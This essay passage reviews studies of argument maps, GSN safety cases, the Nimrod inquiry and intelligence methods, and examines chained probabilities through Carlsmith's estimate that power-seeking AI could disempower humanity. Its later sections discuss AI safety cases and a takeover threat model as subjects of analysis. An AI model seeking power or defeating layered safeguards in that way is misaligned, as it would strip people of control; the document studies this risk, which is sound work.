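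The graphs also contain some of the researchers' own verdicts. In another task, two historians use a painter's letters to argue that he had only one wife, though they disagree about whether she was Serbian or Polish. Roger says that the painter had several wives. The researchers drew arrows from the historians to Roger but none back, partly because they considered a historian more trustworthy than an average person. Students with the graph could therefore read from the arrows whom to trust, which students with only the text had to decide for themselves. None of the graphs had a wrong arrow, so the experiment can't show how many students would have followed one.

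The results for independence are the best evidence of better judgment, because judging well includes ignoring irrelevant material. If two witnesses disagree about whether Lady Gaga's dress was green or red this morning, learning that she has been nominated for a neuroscience award shouldn't change anyone's view of which witness is more believable. On the pair of tasks that the text-only group found hardest, 39.0% of that group kept the same ranking after unrelated arguments appeared, compared with 82.5% of the graph group. The biggest improvement, however, was in anonymity between tasks, which requires people to rank arguments by the pattern of arrows and disregard their content. The painter's graph has the same shape as one about a murder, in which two detectives accuse a woman and her son says she is innocent. A reader who knows something about murders or painters may have good reasons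 to rank the two sets differently.

### Remembering, understanding and judging

A reader can recall an argument without comprehending it, and comprehend it without evaluating it correctly. With the library letter, recall might mean remembering that most teenagers share a bedroom. Comprehension means knowing that the writer offers this as a reason why teenagers need a quiet place to revise. Correct evaluation includes noticing that the letter gives no evidence that the library would be quiet on a Sunday.

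Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping*, tested recall and comprehension with maps much like those made in Rationale. They gave 131 first-year students ten minutes to study 30 claims for and against the idea that computers can think, either as text or as a map. In the recall test, students saw a claim followed by "because" or "but" and had to supply the missing reason or objection. In a lecture hall, students who had studied the map averaged 8.0 out of 28, and those who had read the text averaged 5.8. Among students working alone in booths, the averages were 6.2 for the map and 4.3 for the text.

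In the comprehension test, students judged whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the idea that computers can think. The map readers did slightly worse in both settings (6.6 against 7.1 in the lecture hall, 6.5 against 7.4 in the booths), but the differences could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give a score of 6. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students who expected a test may have concentrated on memorising, and that one lecture on mapping was too little training. Both explanations are plausible, but a test is also unlikely to reveal any benefit when everybody scores close to guessing.

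In another experiment, the improvement in recall was no longer significant after a week. The 286 students studied an argument about whether aggression has biological causes, and 199 of them returned a week later. Immediately after studying, map readers scored 10.8 out of 24 on recall and the other students 7.8 when the argument had 30 claims. With 50 claims, the scores were 6.5 and 5.3. The theory that maps help by relieving memory implies that the advantage should grow as the argument gets bigger, but if anything it shrank.

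Maps can also make the work feel easier. Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), in *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation*, had 25 postgraduates read one debate as text and then explore another as an interactive graph. Participants took longer with the graph (a median of 13 minutes, against 11 for the text) but rated its workload lower (48 out of 100, against 64). Twenty-one liked the graph and nine liked the text. They recalled about as much from each. Thirteen changed their position after the graph and ten after the text, but the difference was not significant, and a change of position is an improvement only if the new position is better supported. Everyone read the text first, so practice may explain some of the reduced effort.

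### Making the diagram during the task

In these experiments, someone else had drawn the maps. If maps help mainly by exposing gaps, a fairer test would have people draw their own.

Daniel Suthers and Christopher Hundhausen ran an experiment with Belvedere, a program for diagramming scientific arguments. In *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues consider it the only properly controlled experiment they reviewed. Suthers and Hundhausen randomly assigned 60 students to three groups of 20, who worked in pairs on an unsolved scientific problem. One group recorded the evidence and hypotheses in a graph, another in a matrix (a grid that sets pieces of evidence against hypotheses), and the third in ordinary text. The students received the information one page at a time and could not go back to earlier pages. Afterwards they took a multiple-choice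 test, and each pair wrote an essay, which the researchers compared with an expert's analysis.

There were no significant differences between the groups. This is weak evidence that diagrams make no difference, because with ten essays in each group the margin of error on an effect size is nearly 0.9 either way. Students also had very little time to get used to the software. The matrix group tended to do best and the text group worst. If this trend is real, the matrix may have beaten the graph because it has a cell for every combination of evidence and hypothesis, so an empty cell shows a connection nobody has considered, while a graph shows only the links someone has drawn.

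Van den Braak and colleagues also describe a study of Convince Me, a program in which users draw a network of evidence and hypotheses and get feedback on how plausible their conclusions are. Ten Berkeley undergraduates used the program and another ten used pencil and paper. The program users' beliefs matched their own arguments more closely, both during the exercises and on a later test without the program. Such consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true, because a person can reason consistently from a false premise. The review doesn't describe how the students were assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start.

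*Text vs. graphs in argument analysis* (2021) reports a study in which twenty people used both text and graph editors to analyse political debates. The study found trade-offs between the two, which is plausible but does not show which kind of editor leads to better judgments of arguments.

### The diagram or the list?

Drawing a map requires separating the argument into claims, but a numbered list also does this and takes less effort to make. If separating the claims were the whole benefit, the map's boxes and lines would be unnecessary.

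Colen, Cnossen and Verheij, in *How much logical structure is helpful in content-based argumentation software*, come closest to testing this. They gave nine Dutch civil law cases to 43 people, mostly students, none of whom were studying law. Each participant had a written explanation of everything needed to solve the cases and a sheet listing the relevant factors, on which they marked whether each factor held.

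Product liability requires a defect and damage, with no exception that applies. An exception applies if the defect appeared after the sale, or if nobody could have known about it given the technology of the time. One version of the sheet listed these factors. A second indented each factor beneath the conclusion it affected and shaded those that counted against liability. A third also had arrows showing whether factors were all needed together or any one was enough, much like the distinction between co-premises and independent reasons.

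Participants made an average of 5.5 legal errors, such as wrongly marking a factor or conclusion, with the plain list, 3.3 with the indented version and 3.1 with the arrows. Errors of logic fell from 3.0 with the plain list to 1.5 with the indented version and 1.1 with the arrows. Everyone had the factors listed separately, so arranging them under the conclusions they affected seems to have helped.

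The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The statistical test assumed that the variance of the error counts roughly equaled their mean, but for legal errors in the plain-list group, the variance was nearly three times the mean, so chance differences between groups of about 14 people would be larger than the test allowed for.

Adding the arrows made no significant difference. Colen and colleagues conclude that the arrows are redundant, because people can tell from the meaning of the factors whether all of them are needed. They argue that the study was large enough to detect a benefit, since it detected the advantage of indentation. But a study that can detect a halving of errors may still miss a further reduction of about a quarter, which is how much the logical errors fell with the arrows. Legal rules may also be unusually easy, since they often spell out which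 conditions go together. Twardy's students, working from ordinary prose, regularly confused co-premises with independent reasons.

Dwyer and colleagues made a similar comparison for recall. After receiving a text about the right to bear arms, 136 students each filled in 12 blanks in a map, filled in 12 blanks in an indented outline, or summarised the text in their own way. The map group recalled 9.4 out of 24, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. Both structured exercises clearly beat summarising. The difference between the map and the outline was not significant after adjustment for reasoning ability, and the researchers suspect that the hierarchy matters most. The gap between the map and outline groups is still about 0.45 standard deviations, which is too large to rule out some benefit from the diagram itself.

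These two studies suggest that much of the benefit comes from showing which claims bear on which, and that indentation can do this as well as boxes can. A numbered list of premises does this only if it also records which lines support which. But both studies are about applying rules or remembering claims, so their results may not hold for finding flaws.

Drawing a map may also help by directing attention to the right parts of a text. *Argument diagramming as focusing device* describes a comparison between LARGO, a program for diagramming legal reasoning, and a word processor in which students highlighted and took notes on the same elements. Students with lower LSAT scores benefited most from LARGO. But LARGO also gave feedback, which the word processor did not, so the benefit may not have come from the diagrams.

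Diagramming the premises doesn't always help people reason from them. In *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* (1993), the psychologists Bauer and Johnson-Laird asked people what follows from pairs of clues. In one puzzle, the first clue is that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both. The second is that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. It follows that either Julia is in Atlanta or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia, because if Julia is elsewhere, both men must be in the cities named. People find this hard, and diagrams that used symbols for inclusive and exclusive "or" had no effect on their performance. For the main experiment, the researchers switched to diagrams that showed the alternative possibilities more explicitly, which left readers less to work out. An argument map shows which claims depend on which, but it doesn't show what would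 follow if one of them were false.

### Rating an argument one disagrees with

Maps might also help people judge arguments for conclusions they dislike. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma showed online participants in North America an argument for building a wall on the US border with Mexico, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Among the prose readers, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did. Among those who saw the map, views on the wall did not predict ratings. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument higher than opponents who read the prose, with an effect size of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1).

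To test whether people were simply impressed by diagrams, the researchers moved the claims around the map without regard to logic, so that it looked similar but contained no argument. The bias returned, with opponents rating the jumbled map 3.6 on average and supporters 4.8. The look of the map therefore cannot explain the result.

This result is promising, but it came from a pilot study with many outcome measures, and the researchers planned to repeat it with other material. The ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. Supporters gave 4.8 to a diagram with no argument in it, and overall the jumbled version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the prose. The quality of the original argument was also never established. If it was good, the map helped opponents set aside their dislike of the conclusion, but if it was bad, the map may have led them to drop a justified objection.

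### Missed flaws and false alarms

Settling that would require a mix of arguments the researchers already knew to be good or flawed, and separate counts of missed flaws and false alarms. None of these experiments had both. Dwyer and colleagues did not ask for verdicts, Mardah and colleagues recorded agreement, and Cullen and Sharma recorded ratings. The Belvedere essays were scored against an expert's analysis, but the scores reflected how well students had identified the important evidence and connections.

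Colen and colleagues came closest. Their logical errors included accepting a conclusion when a necessary factor was missing, which resembles a missed flaw, and rejecting one when every necessary factor was present, which resembles a false alarm. Participants with the indented sheet made fewer errors overall, but because the study added the two kinds together, the totals don't show whether participants made fewer errors of both kinds or only one.

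Different kinds of diagram could lead people to different mistakes. The Belgrade graphs showed only attacks, and readers who had them were more likely to rank Ichiro's unopposed argument above Pierre's. If Ichiro's argument is as weak as it looks, the graphs led more people to miss its flaw. A map that shows every hidden premise could have the opposite effect, because it gives readers more sentences to doubt.

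A finished map can also hide a flaw, because the person who draws it may repair the argument while drawing it. Suppose the mapper of the library letter adds a premise that the building is quiet on Sundays, and supports it with a survey that the letter-writer never mentioned. Readers of the map would then judge a better argument than the one the newspaper printed.

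## Do professionals who set out their arguments formally catch more errors?

There is little evidence that they do. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a structured argument for their safety before regulators will approve them, and safety engineers often draw that argument as a diagram. Hardly anyone has tested whether reviewers find more flaws in a diagram than in prose. Trials of structured methods in intelligence analysis have had mixed results, and lawyers have mostly ignored the charts that Wigmore designed for them.

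### How a safety case works

A safety case is an argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on Toulmin's work to make the argument an explicit part of the case. Two kinds of diagram came out of this period, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes one of them, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as the most common graphical notation for safety cases.

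Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, is safe enough for hospital wards. (The same device is the worked example in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).) A very small safety case might look like this:

```
GOAL: The pump is acceptably safe for use on hospital wards.
|     CONTEXT: Trained nurses set the dose.
|
+-- STRATEGY: Deal with each identified hazard in turn.
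      |     ASSUMPTION: The list of hazards is complete.
      |
      +-- GOAL: The risk of an overdose is acceptably low.
      |     +-- SOLUTION: Results of flow-rate tests.
      |
      +-- GOAL: The risk of air entering the vein is
          acceptably low.
            +-- SOLUTION: Results of bubble-detector tests.
```

In GSN, a goal is a claim and a solution is a piece of evidence. A strategy explains how the lower goals are meant to support the higher one. Context states the conditions under which the claims apply, and an assumption is something the engineers accept as true without argument. Unlike in the map of the library letter, every branch should end in something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report.

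The assumption in this example matters most. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, points out that most safety arguments contain such a step, concluding that the engineers have dealt with all the hazards because they searched adequately and dealt with all those they found. An adequate search can still miss a hazard, so the step is not valid. Replacing "searched adequately" with "found every hazard" would make it valid but, as with the library letter, the premise would then be in doubt, and nobody can fully check that the engineers found every hazard.

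### What two reviewers found

The most useful measurements come from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They chose three real safety cases that a reader could follow without expertise in the field. The cases were for flying aircraft over Europe with less vertical distance between them, storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and managing all of European airspace with a single system. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

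| Safety case | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The reviewers found 43 flaws in 11 pages of GSN and only 2 in 22 pages of prose, but the format may not explain the difference. The cases covered different subjects and came from different organisations, and both reviewers thought the waste case was the most convincing of the three, so it may have been better argued. The two airspace cases were also preliminary, and because the reviewers read only their diagrams, they may have marked as missing some evidence that was in the accompanying text. A fair test would show the same argument to some reviewers as a diagram and to others as prose, which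 Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to do.

Greenwell and colleagues' figures do show how much one reviewer can miss in a diagram. The aircraft case repeated the same bad inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. Counting that inference once, the two reviewers found 15 separate problems. A found 12 and B found 4, and only the repeated inference was on both lists. The researchers suggest that A found a greater variety because A had more experience with logic, so the reader's training may matter more than the notation.

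Some flaws were ones that a diagram should expose. In the aircraft case, four premises supported the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crews' training design was valid. Three were only claims that parts of the training programme had been specified. Anyone following the Holding Hands Rule would have asked what connects "specified" to "valid", because a badly designed course can be specified in great detail. The engineers who drew the diagram either missed this gap or accepted it.

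The whole-airspace case had a subtler problem. One of its arguments went through the regions of Europe one at a time and concluded that the whole airspace was safe, but it left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. Both reviewers caught this fallacy of composition, the mistake of inferring that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. The layout may have helped them, since the gap is fairly easy to see when the regions sit in a row with nothing between them. But it may also have encouraged the mistake, because an author who draws a tree has to divide the problem into branches and can easily treat them as separate.

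There was also one clear false alarm, in which Reviewer A accused the waste case of arguing from ignorance (treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it) but later agreed that the reasoning was fine. Graydon explains why this fallacy is easy to see where it does not exist. A householder who looks inside her garage and sees no car has a good argument that there is no car, even though her only evidence is that she didn't see one. The strength of her argument depends on how thoroughly she looked. A reviewer who recognises the pattern but does not ask how thorough the search was will reject good arguments along with bad ones.

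Nobody knows how many flaws both reviewers missed. The list they compared their work with was the one they had made themselves.

### Would symbolic logic help?

Some computer scientists want to translate safety arguments into symbolic logic so that software can check whether each conclusion follows. Graydon reviewed 20 papers, published up to about 2014, that proposed some version of this. Six of them claimed or implied that a mechanical check would justify more confidence in the conclusion, and none had substantial evidence of a benefit.

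A program can check the form of an argument but not what its words refer to. Graydon shows this with a proof about a fictional business, the Desert Bank: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, so the Desert Bank is next to a river. The software accepts the proof, but a person sees at once that "bank" has changed its meaning.

One of the 20 papers cited the results of Greenwell's team as evidence that safety cases need formal checking. Graydon examined those results and found that the fallacies were of seven kinds, none of them strictly an error of logical form. They included ambiguous wording, missing evidence, irrelevant premises and evidence that did not support the claim above it. A proof checker could not have reliably caught any of the 45 errors. Engineers might have noticed some of them while translating the arguments into logic, but they could also have written a bad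 step down as a rule, which the software would then have applied as written.

Formal logic can also make a safety case harder to follow. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all need to read it, and many of them have never studied logic. That could leave fewer people able to object to the argument. Graydon proposes measuring this by giving volunteers formal and informal versions of one argument and comparing how quickly and how well they understand them. The experiment would be cheap compared with building the software.

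### A practice that spread before anyone tested it

Engineers adopted GSN because it seemed sensible. A Westland Helicopters project to replace a helicopter's mechanical controls with electronic ones chose the notation for "its perceived merits of ease of construction and clarity of review", according to Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly's *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction*. These were reasonable hopes rather than measured benefits.

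Habli and colleagues call the evidence that safety cases work poor. They have little reason to exaggerate its weakness, since they work at York, where much of the early research took place. The main review of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews, and reports from large projects amount to detailed anecdotes. They add that showing some benefit would not be enough, because the time and money could have gone into another safety activity. A rival view is that regulators should write detailed rules for each kind of system and check that engineers follow them. Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail, and they note that testing them is hard because companies rarely publish their cases and no company will pay to assure the same aircraft twice.

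Comparing notations is easier, because it needs only volunteers and a few documents. At NASA, Heavner and Holloway designed two alternatives to diagrams, one in structured prose and one in tables, for readers put off by symbols (*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, 2017). They deliberately did not say which was better. In computer security, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. Those diagrams showed threats and defences rather than reasons, so the result doesn't transfer directly to GSN, but it is a reason to doubt that diagrams are always clearer.

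### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could heat to about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a year or two earlier.

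Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he wrote that the safety case was the best chance anyone had to identify the fatal risk. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, was both open and unclassified.

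The people who signed off the safety case did not need a better way of spotting subtle fallacies, because the document recorded that nobody had finished assessing the hazard. They accepted the safety case at the end of a PowerPoint presentation. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed, and none had helped to write it. The aircraft had been flying for 30 years, and everyone involved assumed that it was safe.

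Haddon-Cave blames organisation and attitude far more than notation, but he also warns about GSN in general. The top box of the diagram already contains the claim that the system is safe, so its author starts from the answer and looks for support. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and he says such complexity gives people false comfort.

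He also passes on a warning from Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, that coloured and hyperlinked diagrams can dazzle both their makers and their readers. Another of Kelly's examples closely fits the Nimrod. A diagram may claim that engineers have acceptably dealt with all identified hazards and refer to a separate log for the details. The argument looks complete, but a reader who doesn't check the log won't learn that four hazards in ten are still open.

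One accident can't show whether structured safety cases do more good than harm. A prose report by the same people in the same hurry might also have missed the fire hazard. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable if engineers use them properly, and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed forces to write them instead of contractors. He also wanted the cases to be much shorter and to be renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Kelly adds that a safety case needs someone skilled at attacking it as well as someone skilled at building it.

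### Safety cases for AI

Many researchers now want AI developers to write safety cases for their most capable systems, because failures in some uses could kill people. Specialists in safety cases regard the method as largely untested, and AI developers would also face its familiar mistakes. For example, a developer might show that each of several safeguards works when tested alone and conclude that the system is safe, without asking whether one trick could defeat them all. Both reviewers found this mistake in the whole-airspace case.

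*LLMs as Judges* examines whether language models could help review GSN safety cases, and concludes that human reviewers are still needed. A language model could help because it can respond to a claim's wording as well as its place in the structure, while a proof checker can't assess wording. But additional objections are useful only if they are correct. Greenwell's two reviewers had to meet and argue about their objections, and one of them changed their mind.

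### Intelligence analysts

The best-known structured method in intelligence work is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. If a foreign factory has gone quiet, the explanations might be a strike, a shortage of parts or a secret move to another site. A report that lorries are still delivering parts counts against a shortage but fits a strike. The analyst marks in each cell whether the evidence fits the explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from just collecting support for their first guess.

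Agencies taught this method for years before anyone tested it rigorously. In 2018, the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a comparison of analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues from the same intake who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. The method uses a grid rather than an argument map, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more orderly procedure leads to a better verdict.

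An American intelligence research agency funded the CREATE programme, which paid university teams to build new tools for reasoning in groups. Monash University's system, BARD, helps a group draw a network of causes and evidence and attach probabilities to it. In the team's main experiment, groups using BARD did much better on invented intelligence problems than individuals working without it. Because the groups had both the diagram and several people to notice one another's mistakes, the experiment can't show how much the diagram contributed. SWARM, from the University of Melbourne, relied more on the group. Its users wrote, criticised and rated draft reports together, mostly in ordinary prose. Van Gelder, who had promoted argument maps for years, helped to lead that project but did not make them compulsory.

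### Wigmore's charts in use

Wigmore's charts separate a witness's statement from the event it describes, which most argument maps don't do. In the poisoning case, a witness said that the dying man had leg cramps. Wigmore would give one symbol to the statement and another to the cramps, with a link between them. A lawyer can then attack the link by arguing that the witness was lying, mistaken or too far away to see, without disputing that cramps would rule out colic. This separation is useful whenever an argument depends on somebody's word.

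The chart also has a key, a numbered list that states in full what each symbol stands for. Even a short trial can need hundreds of entries, which helps to explain why busy lawyers didn't use the method. The scholars who revived it late in the twentieth century used it mainly to teach students and prepare cases. No published study seems to have had jurors or lawyers judge the same evidence with and without a chart, so its value in court is a matter of opinion. Wigmore thought a chart could show people what they believed about the evidence and how they had come to believe it, but not what they ought to believe.

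### Why an essay is harder to judge

A safety reviewer can read the test report at the bottom of a branch, ask the manufacturer for another test, or visit the maintenance hangar. If the argument is wrong, an accident may eventually reveal the error, as it did with the Nimrod. A juror has witnesses and exhibits, and an intelligence analyst sometimes learns later what the factory was doing. Someone reading a theoretical essay about how AI systems might form goals usually has no such checks. The argument's branches end in further claims, many of which rest on analogies or thought experiments. If the reader accepts a false claim, the mistake may go uncorrected until it is too late to matter.

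A safety engineer who sets out an argument formally commits to a definite set of claims, and a reviewer can hold the engineer to them. The reader of an essay has to work out the argument's structure before checking it, so a gap in that reconstruction may be the author's mistake or the reader's own.

Language is likely to cause the most trouble. Across the two GSN cases, Greenwell's reviewers eventually agreed on ten places where the wording was ambiguous or misleading, but only two of the ten had been noticed by both when they read alone. Those were engineering documents about aircraft, whose authors had good reason to be precise. Two careful readers could easily disagree more about an essay whose argument depends on what it means for a machine to "want" something.

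## Does assigning a probability to each premise improve the final estimate?

Assigning a probability to each premise is a good way to find where two people disagree about an argument. It is less certain that doing so makes their final estimates more accurate. People often forget how many things have to be true for a long argument to hold, and multiplying the probabilities corrects that mistake. But multiplying also makes it easy to treat connected premises as independent.

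### The arithmetic

A reader who can't check the premises of an essay can still judge how likely each one is. To combine two of these judgments, the reader multiplies the probability of the first premise by the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A longer list works the same way, with each probability conditional on all the earlier premises being true. If six premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. At 0.8 each, it is about 0.26. Someone who finds every step of a long argument convincing may still have good reason to doubt the argument as a whole.

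Leaving out "given A" can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose A is "it rains on Saturday" and B is "the organisers cancel the village fête". Each has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of B given A is 0.9. The probability of both is therefore 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Ignoring the connection and multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 would give 0.25, which is far too low.

If the argument is valid, the product is the lowest probability its conclusion can have, because the conclusion may also be true for another reason. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 chance that every premise of the library argument about Saturday workers is true. If at least one premise is false, the reader thinks there is still a 0.2 chance that the library should open on Sundays, perhaps because of the teenagers. The probability of the conclusion is then 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 0.44.

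### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the leading example in AI safety. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or political strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

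| Premise | What it claims | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People will be able to build such systems at a practical cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
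| Major failures | Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Some of his probabilities combine different considerations. For alignment difficulty, for example, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the situations it would actually meet, and he expected testing to reveal many problems before release.

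He also warned readers not to put much weight on the total. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. The total can double without a major change of mind, because few people can tell whether they believe something at 40% or at 50%, and adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total to 12%. Subtracting ten from each lowers it to just under 2%.

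These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what one careful person believed in 2021 and of how others responded.

### What the reviewers disputed

Twelve of the reviewers Open Philanthropy invited let Carlsmith publish their comments and probabilities. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They mostly agreed about incentives, and ten of the eleven who gave a figure for that premise put it between 50% and 90%. They disagreed far more about alignment difficulty (0.1% to 80% among those who used Carlsmith's version of the premise) and disempowerment (well under 1% to 95%). The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, with 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Those two answers multiply to 1 in 200,000, so his total would have been tiny whatever he gave for the other four premises.

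The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares the superforecasters' final medians with the answers of Carlsmith and three of the invited reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

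| Premise | Carlsmith | Wallace | Engineer | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 10% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 58% |
| Major failures | 65% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | no answer | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the answers | 5% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 0.2% |
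| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 2% | 2% | 65% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer reached the same total for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thought people probably wouldn't manage to build such systems by 2070, but that if they did and alignment proved hard, major failures were nearly certain. The engineer expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but thought people would learn from smaller accidents in time to prevent major ones. If each had stated only a total, they would have seemed to agree. The breakdown also shows that news of a breakthrough in AI capabilities should alarm Wallace much more than the engineer.

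The breakdown also reveals disagreements that are not about forecasting. The superforecasters gave the catastrophe premise 40%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. He regards this premise as largely a question of ethics, since it asks how bad it would be if AI systems permanently replaced humans in power, and a good record of predicting elections is little help with ethical questions. If the superforecasters had also given it 95%, the product of their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

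Several people gave overall estimates that differ from the product of their premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He worried that long chains of premises make estimates too low, and he may also have been counting other routes to catastrophe. The superforecasters' median overall estimate was five times the product of their median premise probabilities. Such a gap can arise even if each forecaster is consistent. If three people give a pair of premises 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 30% and 30%, their totals are 20%, 20% and 9%, with a median of 20%. But the median for each premise is 30%, and the product of those medians is 9%.

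Some individual answers are harder to excuse. One superforecaster's premise probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%, the same figure they gave for disempowerment. They may have entered the unconditional probability of disempowerment instead of its probability given the earlier premises. If an experienced forecaster can make this mistake on a form that spells out the conditions, other people will too.

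The group's figures were also unstable. When the superforecasters worked alone in September 2022, their medians multiplied to 0.9% and their overall median was 0.3%. By May 2023, after they had discussed the questions and others had joined them, the product had fallen to 0.2% while the overall median had risen to 1%. Good Judgment also asked about a similar outcome in only two steps. The group gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it existed by then, a 6% chance that humanity would lose control of it with catastrophic results by 2200. Those answers multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline could explain some or all of the difference from 1%, so this is only weak evidence that fewer steps lead to higher estimates.

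### The multi-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference entry, describes how Silver reached this figure. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. With two left, Silver's figures implied that Trump had at most a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

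Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Silver's method can make almost anything look unlikely. When people estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier ones have gone well, or fail to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They also prefer middling probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident. And they overlook other routes to the outcome. For example, Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never happened.

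A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage while a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race begins, the chance of passing any one stage is 50%, as Silver assumed. But the chance of passing all six is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, which is about 27%. A candidate who has passed two stages is almost certainly strong, so the correct probability for each later stage is close to 90%.

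Trump's nomination doesn't justify Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method. Things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and even according to the reference entry, a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. The criticism of Silver's last two stages is more convincing, because winning the early contests was strong evidence that Trump could win the later ones, whatever his chances were at the start.

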